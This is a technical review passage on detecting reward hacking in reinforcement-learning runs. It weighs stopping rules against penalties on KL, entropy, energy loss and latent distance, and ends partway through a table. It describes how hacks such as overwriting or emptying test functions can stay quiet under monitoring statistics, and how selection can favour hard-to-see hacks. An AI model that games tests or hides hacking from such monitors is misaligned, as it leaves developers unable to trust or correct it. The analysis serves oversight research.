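$$\frac{P(A \mid T, m)}{P(\neg A \mid T, m)} \;=\; \frac{P(T \mid A, m)}{P(T \mid \neg A, m)} \times \frac{P(A \mid m)}{P(\neg A \mid m)}$$

The left side gives the odds that a passing model is aligned. The first factor on the right measures how well the test separates aligned from misaligned models, and the second gives the odds of alignment before any testing. Training on the test usually lowers the first factor, but it may raise the second by more. In MacDermott's example, a penalty that made every model pass would leave the test useless, but the developer would still be better off if the penalty raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. A developer who can do only one run has even more reason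 to consider training on the test, since discarding a failed model is of little use without another try.

So MacDermott's conclusion about penalties depends on the guess that they don't raise the share of aligned models at all. According to the reply, the existence of a passing neighbour is not enough to establish this. If the rest of the loss strongly favours the failing model over its neighbour, a small penalty won't move it, and a penalty that acts early in training may steer the model toward alignment before the neighbour matters. In the previous section's arithmetic, a penalty on loud hacks raised the share of honest solutions even on a hard problem, which also suggests that penalties help more than MacDermott assumes.

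Discarding models does harm if misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones. The first factor in the formula then falls below one, and the developer would do better to keep the first model it trains. A KL alarm would have this effect in an environment where solving the problems honestly takes the policy further from its reference than hacking does.

### What remains of a hundred runs

As an invented example, suppose a developer starts 100 runs. Without intervention, 60 would end clean, 30 would hack loudly and 10 would hack quietly. An alarm stops most of the loud runs and a few of the others.

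| | Clean | Loud hacks | Quiet hacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Stopped | 6 | 27 | 1 | 34 |
| Kept | 54 | 3 | 9 | 66 |

The share of clean runs rises from 60% to 82%, so a developer who picks a surviving run is much less likely to get a model that hacks. However, quiet hacks rise from 25% of the hacking runs to 75%. They also rise from 10% to 14% of all runs, because the alarm removed many other runs.

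Stopping runs improved the average model, as MacDermott argues, but it also left hacks that are harder to see, as the pessimists argue. No model learned anything from the alarm. Applying the same alarm again to the 66 models that passed would gain nothing, and treating their normal KL as further evidence of honesty would count the same evidence twice. Catching the remaining 12 hacking models requires a measure that doesn't miss the same hacks, such as tests that the model can't overwrite.

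The example also suggests that, to tell selection from learned concealment, an experimenter should count quiet hacks per run started, not per run kept, and compare that rate with the rate in runs that had no alarm. Stopping runs can raise the share of quiet hacks among the runs kept, but it cannot create any, so 100 runs started will never produce more than the original 10. A penalty can produce more than 10 by turning runs that would have hacked loudly into runs that hack quietly.

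### When stopping begins to resemble training

That limit of 10 holds only if the developer never resumes a stopped run. But a developer who has spent weeks on a run would rather return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a new random seed or a different order of prompts.

Suppose a run of 400 steps is divided into 20 equal stretches. In each stretch, a clean policy has a 90% chance of staying clean, an 8% chance of taking up a loud hack and a 2% chance of taking up a quiet one. Once a policy starts to hack, it keeps using the same kind of hack. These numbers are also invented. Without an alarm, 12% of runs stay clean to the end, 70% take up a loud hack and 18% a quiet one. If the developer instead goes back to the start of the stretch and retries it whenever a loud hack appears, 64% of runs stay clean, up from 12%, but the other 36% end with a quiet hack, twice as many as before.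 The additional quiet hacks come from runs that would have ended in a loud hack but got more chances to find a quiet one.

Rolling back also takes little computing time. In this example it adds less than 9% to the total, far less than starting over would, so a developer can do it often. Each stretch begins with weights that got through the previous one without setting off the alarm, so the effects of selection accumulate in a single model much as they do in training. If the developer checked after every step, rolling back would amount to rejecting individual updates, which is close to screening, except that it would apply to whole batches.

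Rollbacks still apply less optimization pressure than a penalty does. A run with 20 checkpoints offers a few dozen chances to select, compared with about 100,000 scored responses in the coding experiment. Rollbacks also provide no gradient toward hacks that look normal in the statistics, so such a hack has to arise by chance before a rollback can favour it.

How far back the developer goes also matters. The reply to MacDermott suggests applying a test early in training, when the model is weaker and less able to get around it. A batch statistic such as KL gives a simpler reason to go back further, because a hack may be present for many steps in too few responses to affect the average. Resuming from a checkpoint saved just before KL crosses its threshold could therefore mean starting with a hack that training has already begun to reinforce.

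The developer can also adjust the alarm itself. Raising a threshold that stops too many good runs may correct a real mistake, since KL also changes when a model learns without hacking. But if the developer sets the next threshold from the runs that passed the last one, any that hacked without triggering the alarm will be counted as healthy. Adjusting the run to suit the alarm carries a similar risk. A lower learning rate will usually keep KL down for a while whether or not the policy is learning to hack, so a developer who tries settings until KL looks normal may find one that only slows learning, including learning to hack.

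Developers also select among recipes, the combinations of data, reward code and settings that they carry from one model to the next. Suppose the 100 runs above came from one recipe, and a second recipe gives 50 clean runs, 5 loud hackers and 45 quiet ones. The same alarm, which stops 10% of clean and quiet runs and 90% of loud ones, would pass 66% of runs from the first recipe and 86% from the second. A developer who preferred the recipe with fewer alarms would choose the second, even though 48% of its passing models hack, compared with 18% for the first. A third recipe that gave 95 clean runs, 3 loud hackers and 2 quiet ones would pass 88% of runs, so the pass rate hardly distinguishes it from the second. Choosing recipes by how few alarms they raise can therefore make hacking more common, even if no reward contains the alarm.

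Developers take some precautions against the equivalent problem when they test finished models. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered whether Goodhart's law had made its alignment tests unreliable and judged the risk to be small. The company had kept the test scenarios out of training, generated many new ones for each round of testing, and included no training data aimed at the most serious kinds of sabotage. New scenarios make it hard for a model to pass by learning particular cases. They give less protection against a training recipe that does well on that whole type of scenario for the wrong reasons. A developer who relies on KL has only a weaker precaution available, which is to measure the same quantity on new prompts.

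The report also contains an example of pressure passing from one model to the next. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts by earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still older ones, some of which had incentives to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic describes this as the main indirect incentive it knows of for the new model's reasoning to look a particular way. The pressure was on text, and the report does not show that it hid anything in Opus 4.6. Still, a developer who leaves a signal out of one model's training can pass on the effects of having used it on earlier models.

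*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some detectors in training and keeping others for evaluation, and it stresses that the two sets should fail in different ways. The same division makes sense for detectors used to stop runs. Once developers have used a statistic to decide dozens of rollbacks, it is no longer a good choice for the final check, even if it never entered the reward.

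### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The arguments so far concern alarms that are right only some of the time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a stopping rule for small problems that provably ends training before the true reward starts to fall. To use it, the developer needs to know how wrong the proxy reward could be, but doesn't need a way to recognize a hack.

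Karwowski and colleagues work with decision problems that have a finite number of states and actions, such as crossing a small grid. They describe a policy $\pi$ by its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function $R$ is a list of the same length that gives the reward for each action in each state. The expected total reward $\mathcal{J}_R(\pi)$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two lists, $\eta^\pi \cdot R$.

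Geometrically, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a region with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90° and training starts inside the region, moving straight along the proxy also increases the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the region, because an action's frequency can't fall below zero. Training then moves along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which can lower the true reward.

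Let $R_1$ be the proxy reward and $\theta$ an upper limit on the angle between it and the true reward. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step satisfies

$$\frac{\mathcal{J}_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - \mathcal{J}_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M_\tau R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, $M_\tau$ removes the parts of the reward that don't affect which policies are better, so $\lVert M_\tau R_1 \rVert$ is the most that any step could gain per unit of change. If $\theta$ is 30°, the developer stops when the gain falls below half of that maximum, because the sine of 30° is 0.5.

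The ratio of the actual gain to the maximum gain is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy direction. When this cosine drops below $\sin(\theta)$, the angle exceeds $90° - \theta$. Some reward function within $\theta$ of the proxy is then more than 90° from the step, so the step would reduce that reward. Since that function might be the true reward, the developer stops.

The guarantee holds for every true reward within the angle $\theta$. If the gain per unit of change also falls steadily during training, the rule picks whichever policy in the run performs best in the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to behave roughly like this. If one does not, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents the decline. Underestimating $\theta$ is more serious, because the final policy can then be as bad in the worst case as if nobody had stopped the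 run.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states, pairing true rewards with proxies at a range of angles. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but it often stopped too soon, which lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

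A language model has far too many states to compute its occupancy measure exactly, since every possible beginning of a response is a separate state. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples, which could take a lot of compute and give noisy results. The nearest equivalent on a developer's dashboard would be the reward gained per unit of KL, but KL is a different measure of distance, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The angle would also be hard to bound, though a developer with a slow but reliable way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement, could estimate it. The rule also protects only the total true reward, so a policy that hacks some problems can satisfy it by solving enough others.

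The same paper weakens the idea that stopping is always safer than penalizing. Karwowski and colleagues use the same limit $\theta$ to derive a penalty that developers could add to the training objective. The penalty lowers a policy's score for behaviour that does not serve the proxy. Maximizing the new objective gives the best worst case among all possible policies, whereas the stopping rule chooses only among the policies that one run passed through. Training against the penalty doesn't undermine it, because the limit on the angle applies to every policy that training could find. A KL threshold based on past healthy runs provides no such assurance about policies trained with a penalty.

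## The view that penalizing the right statistic reduces hacking

Researchers who build penalties for language models look for a statistic that still reliably indicates hacking when training penalizes it. They accept that training will steer a policy away from whatever lowers its reward. But they argue that if the hack itself causes the statistic to change, a policy can keep the statistic normal only by giving up the hack. They also cite results showing that models trained with these penalties tend to give better responses than models trained without them.

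The argument can be put as a condition. Let $r$ be the reward for a response, $s$ the value of the statistic and $\eta$ the weight of the penalty. Training favours the honest response over the hack when

$$\eta\,(s_{\text{hack}} - s_{\text{honest}}) \;>\; r_{\text{hack}} - r_{\text{honest}}$$

In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a hack on a problem too hard for the model earns 3.0 more reward than a failed attempt, so the penalty on the hack must exceed the penalty on the failed attempt by at least 3.0. This must hold for every hack the policy can find, because training will reinforce any exception. Honest improvement must also have little effect on the statistic, or a penalty strong enough to stop hacking will stop learning too. Critics of the ordinary KL penalty say it fails this second requirement because it penalizes any change in token probabilities, good or bad.

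### Energy loss in the final layer

Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and passes on a changed list. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured how much the size of these numbers falls in the final layer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on human comparisons scores the responses.) They define energy loss as

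$$\Delta E(x) = \lVert h^{\text{in}}(x)\rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}}(x)\rVert_1$$

where the L1 norm $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the list. Averaging over the tokens of a response gives one figure per response, so a developer can use it in the reward directly.

They trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on dialogue and on summarizing Reddit posts. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that predicts rewards with a second model. Energy loss in the final layer rose gradually in every run and was much higher in responses that GPT-4 or another detector labelled as hacks. These hacks were habits that the reward model overvalued, such as refusing harmless requests, repeating one idea at length or adding irrelevant material.

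Their method, EPPO, subtracts the change in energy loss from the reward:

$$\hat r(y \mid x) = r(y \mid x) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\text{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\text{RLHF}}(x)\big|$$

SFT marks the reference policy, whose energy loss on each prompt they computed in advance.

To explain the link with hacking, Miao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt $X$ and response $Y$, which measures how much the response depends on the prompt:

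$$I(X;Y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X) + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the average norm of the layer's output minus the average norm of its input. They conclude that rising energy loss lowers the limit, at least up to a threshold, and so makes responses less relevant to the prompt. The formula gives this conclusion little support. Since $\alpha$ is minus the average energy loss, the expected square is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If energy loss rose by the same amount on every prompt, the limit would not change. Their measurements are better evidence. In three models, responses with very high energy loss depended less on the prompt, as measured by how much the prompt helped predict the response.

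Even a firm link of this kind would apply only to hacks that neglect the prompt. An empty run_tests() function responds closely to a prompt that mentions run_tests(), and the theory doesn't imply that such a function would raise energy loss.

A policy could also in principle change its energy loss without changing its behaviour. Llama and Mistral models rescale the final layer's output to a standard size before computing token probabilities, so changing the output's size need not change the text. EPPO is partly protected from this because its penalty is in the reward. The update follows the gradient of the response's log-probability, and that gradient is zero in any direction that leaves the probabilities unchanged. A developer who added energy loss to the loss function would lose this protection, because the gradient of energy loss would then act directly on the hidden states.

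### Distance from ordinary responses

InfoRM takes its statistic from the reward model, which stays frozen while the policy trains. The policy can therefore change the statistic only by writing something different. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, the latent vector $S$, and computes the reward from that. They train it to maximize

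$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is now a pair of responses and $Y$ records which one people preferred. The first term keeps information that predicts the preference, and the second discards the rest, such as sheer length.

They then measure how far a response's latent vector $s$ lies from those of the reference policy's responses, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

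$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each departure relative to the usual spread in that direction. A shift of 2 counts as 1 where responses normally vary by 2, and as 20 where they vary by 0.1. The penalty subtracts $\gamma D_M$ from the reward.

Across four models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks lay far from the reference policy's responses, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close. But Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the hacks clearly, and in the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers were often not hacks. Miao and colleagues use these comparisons to justify their design, so their case for the statistic relies partly on hacks they already knew about.

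They also offer a theoretical reason that doesn't depend on a list of hacks. Many reward functions fit the same human comparisons about equally well, and a cautious developer would give each response the lowest reward that any of them assigns. If the reward is linear in the latent vector and the comparisons involve typical responses from the reference policy, this rule amounts to subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The penalty is then largest where the reward model has the least data.

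The same linear assumption links distance to reward. A response whose reward is three standard deviations above the reference average must lie at a distance of at least three, so no response, whether a hack or honest, can earn an exceptional reward at the centre of the reference distribution. The penalty therefore partly discourages high reward of any kind. The link is also weak when there are many dimensions. With 128, the size used for InfoRM in the energy-loss experiments, a typical response already lies about 11.3 from the centre, and raising its reward by three standard deviations would move it only to about 11.7.

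### Judging a penalty by the statistic it penalizes

Miao and colleagues also use the distance to measure how severe hacking is. If the reference policy's latent vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold that only 1% of the reference policy's responses should exceed. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's responses beyond that threshold. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then climbed steeply. With InfoRM and the distance penalty, it stayed low throughout, which Miao and colleagues take as further confirmation that their methods reduce hacking.

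The low MOP is not independent evidence that hacking stopped, because the penalty discourages large distances in the latent space and MOP counts large distances in the same space. MOP would stay low whether the policy had stopped hacking or had moved to hacks that lie near the centre. A high MOP would have been informative, because it would have shown that the penalty failed to reduce even the distances it targets. The flat energy-loss curves under EPPO have the same weakness. Miao and colleagues also propose using MOP to guide tuning and early stopping, which would make it even less suitable as a final check.

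A statistic that played no part in training is a better check for hacking than the one being penalized. In the energy-loss study, Miao and colleagues examined EPPO's responses in InfoRM's latent space, where training had not penalized distance, and found far fewer outliers than under plain PPO. This is stronger evidence than the energy-loss curve, although this check would also miss some hacks, those near the centre of the latent space.

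Outside judgments of InfoRM came mainly from GPT-4, which compared pairs of responses in both orders. The most useful comparison is between the distance penalty and a KL penalty, since both versions used the InfoRM reward model. For Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the distance penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts and the KL penalty on 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%. But the InfoRM reward model had already removed the visible hacking on the helpfulness prompts, so hacking persisted mainly on the harmlessness prompts. Much of the advantage over KL therefore seems to come from restricting learning less, rather than from preventing more hacking. Against InfoRM with no penalty, the distance penalty did best on harmlessness prompts, winning 39% to 16%, which is better evidence that it reduces hacking.

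EPPO had a wider range of judges, including two human annotators who did not know which method had produced each response. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won, tied and lost against PPO with a KL penalty, using Llama3-8B.

| Judge | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 / 27 / 23 | 55 / 21 / 24 |
| Human annotators | 49 / 32 / 19 | 51 / 29 / 20 |

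Miao and colleagues tried five strengths of the KL penalty, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and GPT-4 preferred EPPO to all five, so the result did not depend on a poorly chosen penalty strength. GPT-4 also preferred EPPO to a length penalty and to several robust reward models. But EPPO had no clear advantage with Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts, where it won 36% of comparisons with the KL penalty and lost 34%.

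These preferences measure the overall quality of responses, which can improve for reasons unrelated to hacking. The hack labels measure hacking more directly. On 200 dialogue responses, GPT-4's labels matched the human annotators' 97.5% of the time. Responses labelled as hacks almost disappeared under EPPO. For summaries, where GPT-4 could not label hacks reliably, Miao and colleagues used InfoRM's outliers instead, which matched the annotators' judgments in 95% of 200 cases.

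GPT-4 and the annotators were looking for kinds of hack described in advance. If the penalty had led to a new kind that readers also found appealing, it would have passed as a normal response and perhaps won the comparison. The coding environment runs hidden real tests in addition to the overwritten ones, but dialogue has no equivalent check. The results therefore support the claim that these penalties reduce familiar hacks with fewer drawbacks than KL much more strongly than they support the claim that no hack can leave the statistic normal.

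### Applying pressure only where something looks wrong

A developer can also keep an ordinary statistic and be more selective about where to penalize it. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this with KL in text-to-image models. One reward measured how accurately the image displayed requested text. Another, GenEval, checked for the right objects in the right numbers, positions and colours. Without a KL penalty, GRPO raised these scores but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

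GARDO compares the proxy reward $\tilde R$ with $K$ other reward models $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_K$ that take no part in the reward:

$$U(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w(\hat R_k(x))$$

The function $w$ gives the share of the batch that an image outscores. If the proxy ranks an image above 95% of the batch while two other models rank it above 40% and 30%, then $U$ is 0.60. Only the roughly 10% of images with the highest $U$ receive the KL penalty. He et al. also reset the reference policy to the current one at least every 100 steps, and they increase the advantage of good images that differ from the rest of their group.

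On a dashboard, KL is used to detect hacking. Here, the comparison between reward models does that, which makes it a kind of monitor, and the KL penalty only restrains the images that the comparison flags. An image that fools all the reward models at once escapes the penalty.

The next table shows results after 2,000 steps of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval. PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 are automatic measures of image quality or fit to the prompt, and none of them was used in training. Both GRPO rows come from runs that did not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

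| | GenEval (rewarded) | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without KL | 0.94 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 6.91 |
| GRPO with KL on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept the full gain in reward and recovered most of the lost quality, though its HPSv3 score stayed below that of the untrained model. The ordinary KL penalty preserved quality better on two of the three measures, but the model learned the task less well. Without the term for varied images, GARDO's HPSv3 score was 8.61, so selective KL accounts for only part of the recovery. He and colleagues also report good scores on Aesthetic and ImageReward, but GARDO uses those two reward models to choose which images to penalize, so they are not independent measures of its quality.

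A separate test measured how well models trained on prompts for one to nine objects could draw ten. The model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without KL and 1% for the original model. A model that had only learned to exploit the counting reward in familiar cases would be less likely to improve on this test, although correctness was still scored automatically.

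Advantages can serve as the warning sign too. Greedy-advantage-aware RLHF rests on the idea that a single token should rarely make a response much better, so a token with an unusually large advantage is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward. At each position, the method compares the sampled token $x$ with the policy's most likely token $x^\star$. Let $p$ be the probability of $x^\star$, and $g$ the amount by which its advantage exceeds that of $x$, in standard deviations. The update is

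$$\Delta\theta = a\,\nabla J(x) + b\,\nabla J(x^\star)$$

$$a = (1-p)(1+g) + p(1-g)^{10}, \qquad b = -(1-p)g + p\big((1-g)^{10} - 1\big)$$

where $J$ is the usual training objective. If $g$ is zero, then $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, which gives the ordinary update. If $g$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.9, then $a$ falls to 0.15 and $b$ to −0.95, so the update mainly pushes down the token that looked too good.

The method's designer tested it on GPT-2 small, with a reward for positive sentiment that normally reached about 0.5 but jumped to 1.0 if the response contained the word "Nietzsche". Fifty models trained in the ordinary way used the word in 85% of responses, and fifty trained with the adjustment used it in 26%. When scored without the bonus, the two groups did about equally well. Both measures are independent of the advantages the method uses. But the adjusted models' reward also rose above 0.5 near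 the end of training, so the method may have delayed the hack more than prevented it. A one-word hack is also the easiest case for a method that looks at single tokens. A hack such as writing an empty test function takes many tokens, each of which may look only slightly better than the alternative. GRPO would need an additional model to use the method, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

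### Checking whether a model games an entropy reward

A developer can also reward a statistic for moving in a desirable direction, which creates a similar temptation. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, found that entropy drops more often and more sharply in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning. They took a drop as a sign that the model had settled some uncertainty, and scored each response by

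$$\text{ERR}(y) = \frac{1}{\log(T+1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - \varepsilon,\; 0)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ and $T$ is the length of the reasoning. A correct answer earned 1 plus 0.3 times this score, up to a total of 1.5. A wrong answer earned 0.1 however its entropy behaved. A second phase of training replaced the entropy bonus with one for correct responses that were short for their group.

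With ERR+, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 68.4% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for ordinary GRPO, and its responses were about a quarter shorter. Those figures come from the best of four seeds, and the mean for ERR+ was 66.1%. The benchmarks check responses against known answers, so the accuracy scores do not depend on entropy. But a model can answer correctly and still inflate its bonus by needlessly raising its entropy and then letting it fall.

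To look for such cycles, Jiang and colleagues divided the sum of the entropy increases in a response by the sum of the rewarded drops, and counted how often entropy changed direction. They expected gaming to increase both figures. The ratio stayed near 1.0, while direction changes fell from 1,013 per response under GRPO to 683 after the first phase and 610 after the second.

The ratio would have stayed near 1.0 in any case. Over a whole response, the rises minus the falls must equal the final entropy minus the initial entropy, which is a few nats at most. After the first phase, the rises and the falls each totaled roughly 280 nats, so the two totals were nearly equal. A policy that doubled every swing would double both totals and leave the ratio unchanged.

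The count of direction changes is more useful, but it fell largely because responses became shorter. Dividing by average length gives 0.44 changes per token under GRPO, 0.42 after the first phase and 0.46 after the second. This is evidence against a policy that pads its responses with extra cycles. It doesn't rule out a policy that makes each cycle larger, and drops of more than 0.5 nats did rise from 6.5 to 12.8 per 100 tokens during the first phase.

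Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues is more relevant to whether those drops were genuine. They took 200 correct responses at each stage, removed the stretches without large drops, and had the model finish from what remained. The model still answered correctly 72.4% of the time before training and 84.3% after the first phase, even though the removed stretches made up a slightly larger share of the text by then. If the new drops had been superficial, the text around them should not have become a better basis for the answer.

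The cap on the reward may explain the lack of gaming better than either check. At the rate measured before training, 1,600 tokens of reasoning would contain about 104 large drops, totaling at least 50 nats. Dividing by $\log 1601$ and multiplying by 0.3 gives a bonus of about 2, four times the cap of 0.5. If the code followed the published formula, a typical correct response already earned the full bonus before training, and inflating its entropy would not have increased the bonus.

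## Whether hacks show up in entropy, advantages and other run statistics at all

The arguments for and against penalties both depend on hacks disturbing the statistic. If they don't, there is no concealment to explain. Suppose ten runs end in hacking while nobody acts on any alarm, and the statistic stays normal in eight of them. A developer then trains ten more models with a penalty on the statistic, and nine of them hack while it stays normal. This is only weak evidence of evasion, because about eight would have done so without the penalty. If the statistic had stayed normal in only one of the first ten runs, the same result would be strong evidence that the penalty had favoured hacks that don't disturb it.

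Few researchers have measured how often hacks fail to show up in KL, entropy or advantages when nobody acts on those statistics. For advantages and entropy, part of the answer follows from arithmetic. The few direct tests mostly involve small models or models that generate images.

### Advantages measure how rare a success is

Take a group of $K$ responses to one prompt, in which $h$ responses hack and score 1 while the rest fail and score 0. The mean reward is $h/K$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(h/K)(1-h/K)}$. GRPO therefore gives each hack an advantage of

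$$A_{\text{hack}} = \frac{1-h/K}{\sqrt{(h/K)(1-h/K)}} = \sqrt{\frac{K-h}{h}}$$

and each failure gets $-\sqrt{h/(K-h)}$. In a group of 16, the values are as follows.

| Hacks in the group | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures |

The formula depends only on how many responses succeed. If the successes were correct solutions instead of hacks, every number in the table would be the same. A large advantage therefore means a success was rare, whether or not it was legitimate.

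Honest training often produces large advantages. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 37% chance of exactly one success in a group of 16, and that success gets an advantage of +3.87. Suppose each step includes 16 problems, four of them this hard, and the policy hacks once in every 1,000 responses. Honest successes then produce an advantage of +3.87 about 1.5 times per step, while a hack occurs about once every four steps. An alarm set to catch the largest advantages would flag about six honest successes for every hack it caught.

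Advantages no longer single out hacks once hacking has spread. If 15 of the 16 responses in a group are hacks, the largest advantage in absolute value is that of the one honest, failed attempt, and if all 16 are hacks, every advantage is zero.

The spread of advantages is more informative in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, by Aphale and Liu, shows that the variance within a group of $g$ responses is then $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$, where $p$ is the chance that a response succeeds. For a group of 16, this is 0.045 when $p$ is 5% or 95%, and 0.234 when it is 50%. The variance would therefore rise and then fall both when a hack spread from a few responses to nearly all of them and when the model learned to solve the problem.

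A developer would probably learn more by splitting the reward by problem. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, an empty test function works on every problem, whereas a model that is learning to program honestly usually solves easy problems before hard ones. If problems that the model had almost never solved all reached full marks within a few dozen steps, better programming would be an unlikely explanation. This check would miss a hack that works on only some problems or adds only a little to the score.

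### Entropy can rise and then fall

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, discuss a formula from earlier work that approximates how one update changes the policy's entropy. Leaving out a factor for the size of the step, it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\approx\; -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\; A(x,y)\big)$$

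The covariance is positive when likely responses have high advantages. Training then makes the policy more predictable, which lowers entropy. When unlikely responses have high advantages, the covariance is negative, and training raises entropy by spreading probability more evenly.

A new hack can do each of these in turn. Consider a simplified policy with only two possible responses, a hack with probability $q$ and a failure with probability $1-q$. Putting their advantages into the formula gives a change proportional to

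$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

This is +0.66 when the policy hacks 10% of the time, zero at 50% and −0.66 at 90%. Entropy therefore rises while the policy hacks less than half the time and falls once it hacks more often than that.

The rise could be too small to notice on a dashboard. Uncertainty about which of two kinds of response to give adds at most 0.69 nats to the entropy of a whole response, or 0.0014 nats per token if the response has 500 tokens. A small mathematics model in *ReCo* (2026) still had an entropy of 0.041 at the end of its GRPO run, about 30 times the per-token increase. The hack's later effect on entropy depends mostly on how varied its text is. Entropy will be low if the policy always writes the same empty function, but may not be if it writes a different fake test for each problem.

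A fall in entropy is weak evidence of hacking because entropy falls in most runs. *ENVS* (2026) cites a finding that the covariance stayed positive throughout training with GRPO, PPO and two other methods, and adds that the decline compounds because each update samples from a policy that the last one narrowed. In an experiment from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and test scores stopped improving around the same time. The normal level of entropy also depends on the method. The mathematics model in *ReCo* finished with an entropy of 0.164 under a modified version of GRPO, four times as high as under standard GRPO, although KL was similar with both. A threshold based on one version would be of little use with the other.

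Entropy can fall even when there is nothing to learn. Chen and colleagues gave responses random rewards. The formula predicts no change in entropy on average, because the advantages are unrelated to the probabilities, but entropy still changed in their experiments. They trace the decline to clipping, which the formula ignores. Clipping limits the relative increase in a token's probability, so with a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points in one update, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points.

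Even a rise in entropy followed by a fall can have causes other than hacking. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) found this pattern in search agents (models that answer questions by querying a search engine) whose language was breaking down. Negative advantages pushed probability away from coherent text, so entropy rose as the agents began to mix letters with stray symbols. Entropy then fell as probability settled on a few common tokens, but the text did not recover.

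Entropy is a useful warning of some failures. Aphale and Liu started GRPO from coding models that had received different amounts of supervised training. For the model with the most supervised training, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 53% to 18% between steps 50 and 200. Its low entropy made the responses in each group nearly identical, which left GRPO with little to learn from. Aphale and Liu could reject such models early by measuring entropy before GRPO and again during the first 150 steps. But a developer who treated every entropy alarm as a sign of hacking would mistake a model that had only stopped learning for one that hacks.

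### Tests where the hack's starting point was known

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, checked whether run statistics change when hacking begins. They trained the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on the combined scores of four reward models (ICT, CLIP, HPS and HP). Human experts judged that the model began to exploit HPS at step 200, producing oversaturated images with vertical stripes. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for one prompt at each of five checkpoints and compared the mean reward, its standard deviation and a KL divergence.

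The mean and standard deviation looked normal at step 200, though KL behaved differently. The mean HPS score fell slightly, from 0.256 to 0.253, while the mean ICT score rose from 0.78 to 0.83, as a developer would hope.

| Reward model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
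| HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
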